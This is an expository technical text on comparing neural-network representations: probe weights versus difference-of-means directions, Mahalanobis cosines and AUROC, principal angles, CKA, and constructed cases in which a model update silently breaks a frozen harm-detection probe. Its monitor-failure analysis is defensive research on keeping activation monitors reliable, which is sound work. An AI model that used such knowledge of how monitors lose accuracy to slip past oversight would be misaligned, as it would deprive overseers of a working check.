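Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is harm plus the length of the request, and the second is length alone. If harmful and harmless requests are equally long on average, only the first coordinate's mean differs between them, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). But the best probe is (1, −1), which subtracts the length and leaves the harm. Both directions are correct, yet the cosine between them is only 0.71.

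Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction for brain imaging in 2014, using the terms "filter" and "pattern". *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies these terms to neural networks. The probe is a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, and the difference of means is a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

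A formula connects them. Let δ be the difference of means and Σ_W the covariance of the activations within each class, averaged over the two classes. Fisher's discriminant, the linear probe that best separates the classes relative to their spread, is

w = Σ_W⁻¹ δ.

The inverse gives less weight to directions in which examples within a class vary a lot. Multiplying w by the total covariance Σ gives a multiple of the difference of means, δ. If π is the share of positive examples, then Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, so Σw = δ + π(1 − π)(δᵀw)δ.

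Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, checked this on 150 probes in two language models. Each probe takes an activation from the model's written-out reasoning and predicts whether inserting it into a second run, in which the model must answer immediately, will produce the right answer. Multiplying the covariance by the probe's weights gave almost exactly the difference of means (median cosine 0.99). The median cosine between the weights and this product was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

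The weights were also less stable than the differences of means. Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and measured the cosine between the two least similar fits. The median was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for the differences of means. A cosine of 0.8 between probes from two datasets may therefore be no lower than the cosine between refits on a single dataset.

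Sadeghi and Becker looked for the best directions for probing and steering between these two extremes. They added λ times the identity matrix to Σ_W before inverting it. A large λ gives the difference of means, and with a smaller λ, the covariance affects the direction more. In three language models, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had λ close to the average within-class variance and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Directions closer to the difference of means worked better for steering. When side effects on unrelated text were equal, the best truthfulness probe shifted the models' answers 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did.

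In Gemma, the difference of means for truthfulness barely detected the concept (AUROC 0.60), but adding it still changed the model's answers. So a small cosine between a probe and a steering vector is not evidence that either has failed, or that the model represents the concept in two unrelated ways. Cosine comparisons should use directions found by the same method, whether probe weights or differences of means.

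### Stretched coordinates

The two kinds of vector also respond differently to a change of coordinates. Suppose an invertible matrix M turns every activation x into Mx. A difference between activations changes in the same way, so δ becomes Mδ. The probe must become (Mᵀ)⁻¹w, because it then gives each input its old score:

((Mᵀ)⁻¹w)ᵀ(Mx) = wᵀM⁻¹Mx = wᵀx.

If M is a rotation, (Mᵀ)⁻¹ equals M, so every cosine stays the same. For other matrices, (Mᵀ)⁻¹ and M differ, and only the product wᵀδ is guaranteed to stay the same, as Murphy and Brostow note.

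Multiplying the second coordinate of every activation by 10 preserves the information in the activations but can change the cosine similarity between concept directions. If the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are probes, they become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. If they are differences between activations, they become (1, 10) and (1, −10), with a cosine of −0.98.

A transformer with RMSNorm can absorb a rotation of its residual stream but not such a stretch. Many researchers introduce stretches themselves by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe. Mehrafarin and Konstas do this too, but they convert the probe's weights back to the original coordinates before comparing them with anything. Without that step, they would be computing a cosine between vectors in two different coordinate systems.

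Linear maps between models can also stretch activations. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes to Gemma using the rule for mapping probes, the probes achieved 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. When they used the rule for mapping differences between activations, the probes achieved at most 17%.

### Choosing an inner product

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a related problem in linear models used for recommendations. Such a model might give each viewer and each film a vector and predict a rating from their dot product. Multiplying one coordinate of every viewer's vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every film's vector by 10 leaves all the predictions the same but changes the cosines between films. Steck and colleagues proved that the cosines are arbitrary for some models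 and depend on the penalty used in training for others.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the training objective causes the problem, and that requiring every vector to have length 1 during training removes this freedom to rescale. This is a good defence of search systems trained this way, but it doesn't apply to concept directions. Nobody trains a language model so that its concept directions have length 1, and dividing by their lengths afterwards does not undo a stretch.

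A few coordinates can also dominate the cosine. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) compared cosines between the activations of different words before and after removing a single coordinate. In layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. Differences of means come from the same kind of activations, so the same coordinates can dominate their cosines.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends relying on quantities that stay the same under every invertible linear map. One such quantity is uᵀGv, which replaces the dot product u·v and requires choosing a matrix G that changes along with the coordinates.

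Park, Choe and Veitch proposed one answer in 2024, the causal inner product. A language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its last activation and an output vector for that token. A concept such as gender has one direction among the output vectors, for instance from "king" to "queen", and another among the activations. The causal inner product makes the directions of two concepts perpendicular if the concepts can vary independently, as gender and language can. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that it also converts a concept's direction among the output vectors into its direction among the activations.

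In practice, G is the inverse of the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary, as in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026). If a matrix A stretches the output vectors, their covariance C becomes ACAᵀ, and the factors of A cancel in the inner product, so cosines computed with G do not depend on the coordinates. But G is computed from the model's vocabulary, so it is the same whether a monitor is applied to customer service chats or computer code. G also makes independent concepts perpendicular by design, so a right angle between two of them is weak evidence about how the model represents them.

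### The Mahalanobis cosine

For probes, a more useful G is the covariance Σ of the activations on which the probes will run. This gives the Mahalanobis cosine:

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

The Mahalanobis cosine is the Pearson correlation between the two probes' scores on the same inputs, because its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

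Two probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) have an ordinary cosine of 1/√26, or 0.20, which suggests they are quite different. If the data has a variance of 1 along the first coordinate, 0.0001 along the second and no correlation between them, the Mahalanobis cosine is 1/√(1 + 25 × 0.0001), or 0.999. The large second weight hardly matters because it multiplies a coordinate that barely changes from one input to the next.

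The ordinary cosine can also be high when the Mahalanobis cosine is low. With the two variances swapped and weights of (1, 0) and (1, 0.2), the ordinary cosine is 0.98 but the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.05, because almost all the variation in the second probe's score now comes from the second coordinate.

The Mahalanobis cosine stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates, provided that both probes change with the activations. It still detects a probe that was not changed with them. After the quarter turn in the example with four requests, the old harm probe and the corrected one have a Mahalanobis cosine of 0, and their ordinary cosine is also 0. Like CKA, the Mahalanobis cosine is unaffected by a constant shift of all the activations, so it can't detect the extra false alarms that such a shift causes.

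### From a cosine to an AUROC

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) proved in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* that Mahalanobis cosine similarity can predict how well a probe will work on a new dataset. They compare the probe w with a reference probe w*, which is Fisher's discriminant for the new dataset. The theorem assumes that the new dataset has equally many positive and negative examples and that each class has some variance in every direction. The result for AUROC also assumes that the probe's scores within each class are normally distributed.

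Let s be the distance between the two classes' mean scores, measured in within-class standard deviations:

s = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣ_W w)

Let z be the largest value of s that any linear probe can reach, which is the value for w*. Then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

Mahalanobis cosine = (s/z) × √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

The second formula follows from the decomposition Σ = Σ_W + δδᵀ/4, which holds for balanced classes. Since Σ_W w* = δ, we get Σw* = (1 + z²/4)δ. The numerator of the Mahalanobis cosine is therefore a multiple of wᵀδ, the difference between the classes' mean scores. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two scores gives the formula.

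For large z the cosine approaches s/√(4 + s²). Both it and the AUROC rise steeply near s = 0 and then level off, so plotting the AUROC against the cosine gives a nearly straight line, with slope 1/√π (about 0.56) at s = 0.

| Separation s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

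Ying and colleagues tested the law by training probes on one truthfulness dataset and applying them to another. The ten datasets range from statements about logic and ethics to cases where a model lies in a role play or about insider trading. They fit the reference probe and the covariance on half of each target dataset and measured AUROC on the other half. The table gives R², the share of the variation in AUROC explained by a linear fit to each cosine.

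| Probes compared | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Gender, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| General language tasks, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The ordinary cosine predicts almost nothing for general language tasks, such as sorting news by topic and judging film reviews. Rescaling each coordinate by its own variance, which leaves correlations between coordinates out of Σ, doesn't fix this. R² was then 0.002 for the general tasks and 0.438 for truthfulness.

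The near-perfect fit is less surprising given that z was above 20 in all these experiments. When z is that large, the reference probe's scores hardly vary within a class, so they nearly copy the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine is then close to the correlation between the old probe's scores and the labels, which equals s/√(4 + s²) for balanced classes. Anyone with the labelled examples needed for the reference probe could measure the old probe's AUROC on them directly, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why the ordinary cosine misleads than for replacing a test.

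### Where the law fails

The straight line depends on assumptions about the covariance and z. Using the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance changes the cosine to s/z, which doesn't level off as AUROC does, and lowers R² for truthfulness from 0.98 to 0.83. In simulations with z between 0.1 and 2, each value of z gave a line with a different slope, and a single line fitted to all the results had an R² of 0.67.

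Using a difference-of-means direction as the reference lowers R² to 0.79, which fits the distinction between reading and moving. The theorem multiplies the difference of means, δ, directly by the probe's weights, as wᵀδ. Using δ in place of a probe multiplies it by the covariance one time too many, which exaggerates the high-variance directions.

Unequal classes are the most serious problem for monitors, because harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic. For general π, the factor 1/4 in the formula becomes π(1 − π). A probe with s = 2 and a very large z has a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.71 when the classes are balanced. If only 1% of requests are harmful, the cosine falls to about 0.20, although the probe and its AUROC of 0.92 are unchanged. Cosines computed with the covariance of live traffic should therefore be much smaller than those from balanced tests.

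### Different probes for the same images

Two probes' directions can also have a high cosine because the probes share a mistake. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied directions for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, in the image classifier ResNet50. For each object, they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then trained a second probe to recognise images that the first had wrongly flagged. Although none of its training images contained the object, the second probe detected the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe.

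The two probes for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, while the probes for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44. Both probes for an object evidently relied on its usual surroundings, such as roads in the case of cars. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues gave the test images random backgrounds, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell to 55%, barely above chance.

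In a comparison on the same images, classifier weights and differences of means gave almost identical directions with 10 training examples but clearly different ones with 50. One likely reason is that a handful of points in a very high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart, so the widest gap between the classes lies along the difference of means. With more examples, the classifier can use correlations among coordinates, which the means don't capture.

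The baseline cosine also depends on how the directions are computed. Directions for different objects had an average cosine of 0.09 when they came from classifiers and 0.21 when they were differences of means. A cosine of 0.2 between two concepts would therefore be ordinary for differences of means but notable for classifier directions.

### How directions turn from layer to layer

The direction for a concept depends on the layer, even when the model, method and dataset are fixed. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed difference-of-means directions at every layer of 29 language models for 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and deception. Henry also measured how far apart the examples with and without the concept were at each layer, relative to their spread. This separation rises and falls with depth, and Henry divided each model into segments around the peaks in separation,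 usually one to three per concept.

The average cosine between the directions at the first and last layers of a segment was 0.285, and it was below 0.5 for 91.5% of model-concept combinations. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this. When Henry split the examples in half and computed a direction from each half at the same layer, the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.97 across seven models. However, that check used the layers with the greatest separation, and directions at the start of a segment are probably noisier. In Gemma 2 2B, which Henry checked separately, the cosine between the two halves was lower, at 0.76.

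The figure of 0.285 also depends on where the segments begin and end, because a direction can turn further over a longer segment. The largest change between neighbouring layers depends much less on segment length, and the cosine between the layers at that point averaged about 0.62.

The cosine between the directions at two layers can be small even if the model has kept the earlier direction, because the residual stream is a running sum and later layers may have added more to it. If everything they added were perpendicular to the original difference of means, a cosine of 0.285 would correspond to an addition 3.4 times as long as the original, and the original would still be there in full.

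The layer is therefore part of the definition of a monitor's probe. The cosine between a direction from one layer of the old model and a direction from a different layer of the updated model could be 0.3 even if the update had changed nothing.

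## Principal angles, and five ways the four measures can disagree

A cosine compares two directions. If a concept takes up several directions, two researchers can pick different ones and find a low cosine, even though both directions lie in the same subspace of activation space. Principal angles compare whole subspaces.

### Computing the angles

The first principal angle between two subspaces A and B is the smallest angle between any vector in A and any vector in B. The second is the smallest angle among the vectors that are perpendicular to the first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. In the notation of *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026),

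cos θᵢ = max u·v,

where u and v are unit vectors from A and B, each perpendicular to the vectors already chosen from its own subspace.

The principal angles come directly from the singular values of a matrix. Let the columns of U and V be orthonormal bases of A and B, meaning perpendicular unit vectors that span them. Every unit vector in A is Ua and every unit vector in B is Vb, for some unit vectors a and b, so the cosine between two such vectors is aᵀ(UᵀV)b. The largest value of this expression is the largest singular value of UᵀV. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) repeats the argument without the first pair and shows that the remaining singular values are the cosines of the remaining angles.

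Suppose one dataset gives a plane for harm with the basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another dataset gives a plane with the basis (0.71, 0.42, 0.57) and (0.71, −0.42, −0.57). The four cosines between the basis vectors are the entries of UᵀV:

| | (0.71, 0.42, 0.57) | (0.71, −0.42, −0.57) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.42 | −0.42 |

No vector in the first pair has a cosine above 0.71 with a vector in the second. The planes still share a direction, because the second pair adds up to a multiple of (1, 0, 0), which also lies in the first plane. The singular values are 1 and 0.6, so the principal angles are 0 and 53 degrees.

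Researchers often reduce the angles to one number, the mean of their squared cosines, called the overlap. In this example the overlap is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. Two planes whose principal angles are both 34 degrees also have an overlap of 0.68, although they share no direction. The separate angles are therefore worth checking when there are only a few.

Two single directions have one principal angle, the angle between the lines through them, and its cosine is the absolute value of the cosine between the directions. A probe and its opposite therefore have a principal angle of 0, although they rank requests in opposite orders. All the principal angles are also 0 when one subspace lies inside a larger one, so a small subspace can look identical to a large one that also contains many other directions.

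### Chance level

Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d, as *Keep It CALM* (2026), a paper on removing unsafe concepts from image generators, states. The squared cosine between a random vector and any one of d perpendicular axes averages 1/d, so the squared cosines for the k axes that span one subspace add up to k/d on average. Averaging over the basis of the second subspace doesn't change this. In 4,096 dimensions, the expected overlap is about 0.0005 for two planes and nearly 0.1 for two 400-dimensional subspaces.

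The baseline depends on which average a paper reports. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), a study of small transformers learning arithmetic, averages the cosines without squaring them. For random 11-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space, the average was 0.248, while the expected squared cosine is 11/128, or 0.086. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) averages the angles themselves and finds an average of about 88.7 degrees for random subspaces of a language model's residual stream.

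All these baselines assume that every direction is equally likely, but subspaces computed from activations lean towards the high-variance directions whatever the concept, as differences of means do. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared the "persona" directions brought out by training language models on bad financial advice and on dangerous advice about sports. The overlap was 0.57 in the original coordinates and 0.04 after whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in all directions. Compared with k/d, 0.57 would have looked like overwhelming evidence of a shared direction.

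### What each measure ignores

Replacing V with another orthonormal basis of the same subspace multiplies UᵀV by an orthogonal matrix, which doesn't change its singular values. Rotating both networks' activations by the same Q doesn't change them either, since (QU)ᵀ(QV) = UᵀV. Rotating only the second network's activations changes the matrix to UᵀQV, and the principal angles can then take any value.

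The table extends this to the other measures. Its entries apply when the researcher recomputes the directions and subspaces after each change, from differences between activations or from mean-subtracted activations.

| Change | CKA | Procrustes distance | Cosine between directions | Principal angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate both networks in the same way | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotate one network only | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
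| Double all activations in one network | Same | Changes, unless rescaled first | Same | Same |
| Add one vector to every activation in one network | Same | Same, if centred | Same | Same |
| Stretch one network along one axis | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Choose another basis for the same subspace | Not applicable | Not applicable | Can change | Same |
| Reverse one direction | Not applicable | Not applicable | Changes sign | Same |
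| Move a monitor's threshold | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The CKA entries follow Kornblith and colleagues. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) is one study that rescales the activations before computing Procrustes distance.

Five constructed cases show how these differences affect a frozen probe. In each, the probe's scores for harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves of equal width. "Standard deviation" means the spread within one class unless stated otherwise.

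### Case 1: the whole space turns by 90 degrees

A quarter turn of the plane can be extended to any even number of dimensions by rotating the coordinates in pairs. In four dimensions, this sends (a, b, c, d) to (−b, a, −d, c). Every rotated vector is perpendicular to the original, because their dot product is −ab + ab − cd + cd = 0.

As in the example with four requests, CKA is 1 and Procrustes distance is 0, but the cosine between any concept direction and its rotated version is 0, and a frozen harm probe no longer detects harm.

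The principal angles depend on which subspace the concept occupies. If the concept subspace is spanned by the first and third axes, the turn moves it to the second and fourth, and both principal angles are 90 degrees. If it is spanned by the first and second axes, the turn maps the plane onto itself, and both angles are 0. The frozen probe fails in both cases. So when both angles are 0, the concept is still in the same subspace, but a probe that reads one direction in it may need refitting.

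### Case 2: noise replaces a quiet concept

Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated dimensions. The first has a standard deviation of 10 over all requests and is unrelated to harm. The second has a standard deviation of 1 and carries all the information about harm. An update keeps the first dimension and replaces the second with random noise of the same standard deviation.

CKA depends on squared variances, which are 10,000 for the first dimension and 1 for the second. Only the first dimension still matches across the two networks, so

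CKA = 10,000 / (10,000 + 1) = 0.9999.

Procrustes similarity is one minus half the squared Procrustes distance after rescaling. It depends on the variances themselves and is 100/(100 + 1), or 0.990. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) attributes this difference in how the measures weight the principal components to the matrix norms they use. Both scores are close to their maximum, even though no probe of any kind can recover harm from the new activations.

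Recomputing the direction doesn't reliably reveal the problem. Suppose someone labels new requests, unaware that the activations no longer reflect the labels, and computes a difference of means. That difference is entirely sampling error, which is ten times larger along the first dimension, so the new direction usually points roughly along that dimension. Its median absolute cosine with the old harm direction is 0.10, which is low enough to raise suspicion.

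Fisher's discriminant gives the opposite impression. It divides each coordinate of the difference of means by that coordinate's variance, which makes the sampling error ten times larger along the *second* dimension. The cosine between the new probe and the old one then has a median absolute value of 0.995 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The principal angle, which ignores the sign, is typically about 6 degrees. The new probe lies close to the old direction only because activations vary little along it. A real model has thousands of low-variance dimensions, and the probe would spread over all of them, so such a high cosine would be unlikely. But the example is a good reason to check a refitted probe's accuracy on fresh data before interpreting its direction.

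### Case 3: every score shifts by half a standard deviation

An update adds the same vector to every activation and raises every score by half a standard deviation, half as much as in the earlier example. CKA, the cosine and AUROC again stay the same, and so do Procrustes distance (after centring) and the principal angles.

A threshold with a false-positive rate of 1% lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean of the harmless scores. If the shift raises scores by half a standard deviation, the threshold lies only 1.83 above the new mean, and 3.4% of harmless requests exceed it. If the shift lowers scores by the same amount, the false-positive rate falls to 0.24%, but with class means two standard deviations apart, the monitor catches 20% of harmful requests instead of 37%.

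An upward shift of 0.27 standard deviations doubles the 1% rate and a downward shift of 0.25 halves it, which Shire and Kim already count as failure. In 4,096 dimensions with equal variance, a typical activation lies 64 standard deviations from the mean, so even a measure that didn't subtract the mean would barely change after such a shift. Scoring harmless requests reveals the shift directly and requires no harmful examples.

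### Case 4: the harm direction turns by 30 degrees

Now the activations have equal noise in every dimension, the two class means are three standard deviations apart, and harmless requests are centred on the origin. An update rotates the activations in the plane containing the harm direction and one neighbouring axis. CKA stays at 1, Procrustes distance stays at 0, and the principal angle between the old and new harm directions equals the rotation angle.

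The noise is equal in every direction, so rotation doesn't change it. For the frozen probe, rotation only shrinks the separation between the classes from 3 to 3 cos θ. By the formula given earlier, AUROC is then Φ(3 cos θ/√2).

| Turn | Cosine | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.967 | 61% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.856 | 20% |
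| 90° | 0 | 0.500 | 1% |

The turn that lowers the cosine to 0.87 reduces the probe's AUROC by less than 0.02. But with a strict threshold, the share of harmful requests that the monitor misses rises from 25% to 39%.

The small loss of AUROC also depends on the noise being equal across axes. If the neighbouring axis has a standard deviation of 10 instead, the same 30-degree rotation makes the frozen probe pick up half of that axis's variation. The spread of the probe's scores grows from 1 to about 5, and AUROC falls to 0.64, while the cosine is still 0.87. As with the Mahalanobis cosine, the covariance of the activations determines how much an angle matters.

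A turn can also shift the scores. If the harmless requests were centred ten standard deviations out along the neighbouring axis instead of at the origin, the same 30-degree turn would move all their scores by five standard deviations. At the old threshold, the monitor would flag nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on the direction of the turn. AUROC would be the same as if the requests were centred at the origin.

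### Case 5: two perpendicular directions in one plane

Language models arrange the months roughly in a circle, and probes can recover this circle from the activations at the month's name. Reading a position on the circle takes two probes, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine. Suppose one team counts the months from January and another from April, a quarter of a circle later. The first team's cosine probe is highest for January and lowest for July, and the second team's is highest for April and lowest for October. If the circle is undistorted, the two cosine directions are perpendicular, and so are the two sine directions.

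The two teams' probes span the same plane, but comparing matching probes therefore gives cosines of 0 and 0, which would suggest unrelated concepts. The first team's sine probe is the second team's cosine probe. With each team's pair as a basis, UᵀV has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), so both singular values are 1 and both principal angles are 0. CKA and Procrustes distance add no information, because both teams use the same activations from the same model.

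This can also happen without a circle. Principal components are ranked by variance, and if two have nearly equal variance, a slightly different sample of requests can swap or mix them. The cosine between the first components from the two samples could then be anything from 0 to 1, even though the plane spanned by the two components stays almost the same. Principal angles are the right measure of whether two samples identify the same plane. But someone who has deployed the January probe needs to compare directions within the plane, because that probe can't distinguish April from October.

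### Principal angles between kinds of refusal

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, used principal angles to test whether a model's refusals of different kinds of request share an internal mechanism. They gave GPT-4 and Gemini examples and had them generate 100 requests in each of five categories, such as copyright violations and deception. They gave the model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and took the difference between the two final-token activations. They then removed the two directions most closely related to the overall decision to refuse, and used the top two principal components of what remained to define a plane for each category.

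The second column of the table gives the average overlap between planes for different categories, over the last 12 layers. The third gives the overlap when Sharma and colleagues recomputed the plane for a single category from resampled requests, at the eighth layer from the output.

| Model | Different categories | Same category, resampled | Correlation of overlap with side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
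| Llama-3-8B | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.266 | 0.402 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.332 | 0.331 | 0.21 |

All the overlaps are hundreds of times the chance level of about 0.0005. Sharma and colleagues conclude from the third column that the planes are stable. However, comparing it with the second column shows that in Llama and Mistral, planes for different categories overlap about as much as two estimates of the plane for one category. An overlap of 0.33 in Mistral could therefore come from categories with quite distinct planes, or from categories that share one plane that 60 training requests are too few to estimate precisely. The two columns cover different layers, so they aren't perfectly comparable, but resampling is a much more useful baseline than random subspaces.

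Sharma and colleagues also report that the overlap is high before they remove the decision directions, because all categories share them. Their averages match this only for Llama, where removing the directions lowers the overlap from 0.833 to 0.667. The overlap rises slightly in the other two models, from 0.246 to 0.266 in Gemma and from 0.301 to 0.332 in Mistral.

The last column concerns side effects. Sharma and colleagues removed one category's plane from the activations and measured how much this changed the model's preference between refusing and complying for another category. Removing a category's own plane had 147 to 319 times the effect of removing random planes, so the planes do affect the model's behavior. But overlap predicts the side effects poorly. Even in Llama, where the correlation is 0.43, overlap accounts for only 18% of the variation in their size. In Gemma, removing the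 plane for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of sexual or otherwise harmful requests, while removing the planes for those requests had little effect on refusals of deceptive ones. Overlap can't explain this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. Side effects also tended to be larger when the removed plane was close to the decision directions, although this pattern was weak in Mistral.

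### Controls for a high overlap

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared persona subspaces across four subject areas, including programming and sport. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, processed the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The differences between the activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each area. The average overlap between areas was 0.513, or 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120.

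That ratio is not decisive by itself, because Nadaf ran the same procedure on differences in style, such as formal versus casual wording, and found an even higher overlap of 0.801. High overlap between areas is unsurprising for style, since formal wording is much the same in medicine as in programming. A more informative test was whether the persona subspaces simply captured style. Nadaf combined the areas into one eight-dimensional persona subspace and one style subspace, and these overlapped by 0.182. This is more than 100 times the chance level but well below the overlap of the persona subspaces with one another, so persona and style are related but mostly distinct in this model.

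Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, checked a high overlap between subspaces by intervening on the model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August. For each task, they searched for a subspace that holds the answer, meaning that copying this part of the activation from one prompt into another also transfers the answer. They trained the subspaces separately, with eight dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and sums. Around layers 16 to 20, the average cosine of the principal angles between the tasks' subspaces rose far above the value for random subspaces.

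If the tasks share a representation, copying the part of the activation that holds the answer to a sum into a question about months should produce a month. Copying that part from 6 + 8 made the model answer February, which is month 14 if counting continues past December. In the other direction, copying from the question about August into a sum produced 14. Across months, weekdays and hours, copying from sums gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time at the best layer. This is stronger evidence of a shared representation than any overlap, since two subspaces could lie close together while later layers use them for different purposes.

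Large principal angles between two subspaces also need checking, because both subspaces may still encode the same concept. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) looked for subspaces that encode gender and profession in BERT's activations for short biographies. One method used a classifier's weights, and the other used LEACE, which was designed to erase concepts. The two methods found distinct subspaces, but a new probe could read the concept from either one as well as from the full activations. Much of the information was still readable from the remaining dimensions after the classifier's subspace was removed, so BERT evidently stores these concepts redundantly.

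### CKA and cosine after noisy fine-tuning

In the constructed cases, the conflicts between CKA and cosines come from rotations. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports both measures for real training runs. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They trained some copies on clean data and others on data in which they had corrupted 20% to 40% of the examples with wrong answers, typing errors or grammatical mistakes. They then compared a clean and a noisy copy layer by layer, using CKA and an average cosine. To compute the cosine, they subtracted each copy's mean activation and compared the two copies' activations for the same input. This cosine compares whole activations rather than concept directions, but like a cosine between concept directions, it depends on the coordinates.

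Noisy training changed how the inputs were arranged relative to one another, rather than merely rotating the activations. The paper points out that rotation alone could lower the cosine to any level but would leave CKA near 1. Clean copies trained with different random seeds had a CKA of at least 0.890 with one another, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 for noisy copies. Wrong answers lowered both the cosine and CKA the most, and both fell mainly in the later layers, where probes found most of the information about the task.

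A low CKA did not always mean a changed prediction, either. For Qwen2 on sentiment classification with 40% wrong labels, CKA at the last layer was 0.260 for test examples whose predictions had changed and 0.612 for those whose predictions had not.

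## Rival definitions of "the same representation"

CKA, Procrustes distance, cosines and principal angles can all be correct and still disagree, because each assumes a different definition of sameness. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies which changes count only as changes of description. Few properties of the representation stay the same if a researcher allows many such changes, but allowing few can lead the researcher to mistake an artifact of the coordinates for a fact about the model.

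Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two networks of the same width on the same inputs, with one row per input. Researchers use at least five definitions of "the same representation", often without stating them.

| Definition | Condition |
|---|---|
| Same up to rotation | After centring, Y = XQ for some rotation Q |
| Same up to an invertible linear map | After centring, Y = XM for some invertible matrix M |
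| Same axes | After centring, Y = XPS, where P reorders the coordinates and S rescales each one |
| Same under a fixed readout | Yw = Xw for a given probe w |
| Same effect under intervention | The same change to both networks' activations has the same effect on their outputs |

Every rotation is an invertible linear map, so the second definition is looser than the first. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) checked this ordering on 12,459 pairs of layers from image classifiers. In every pair, the best linear map fitted at least as well as the best rotation with rescaling, which fitted at least as well as the best rotation alone. They conclude that similarity depends on what the decoder applied to the activations can compute. A frozen probe is the strictest decoder, since it is applied to the activations without mapping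 them first.

### Rotations and invertible linear maps

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, give a mathematical reason to treat rotations as special. They studied two-layer linear networks, where the hidden activation is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ preserves the output but changes the hidden activations. If the weights must also be as small as possible, the solutions to a task differ only by a rotation of the hidden activations. The dot products between the hidden activations for different inputs are then the same in every solution, so CKA between any two solutions is 1. They also prove that robustness to random noise in the weights favours solutions whose hidden activations are unique up to rotation. Good generalisation and robustness to noisy inputs do not favour such solutions.

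Networks with larger weights than necessary are the counterexample. In the example with four requests, if the network multiplies the phrasing coordinate by 10 and divides the weights applied to it by 10, the outputs stay the same, but CKA between the old and new activations is only 0.24. RMSNorm would prevent this rescaling, but a plain linear layer allows it.

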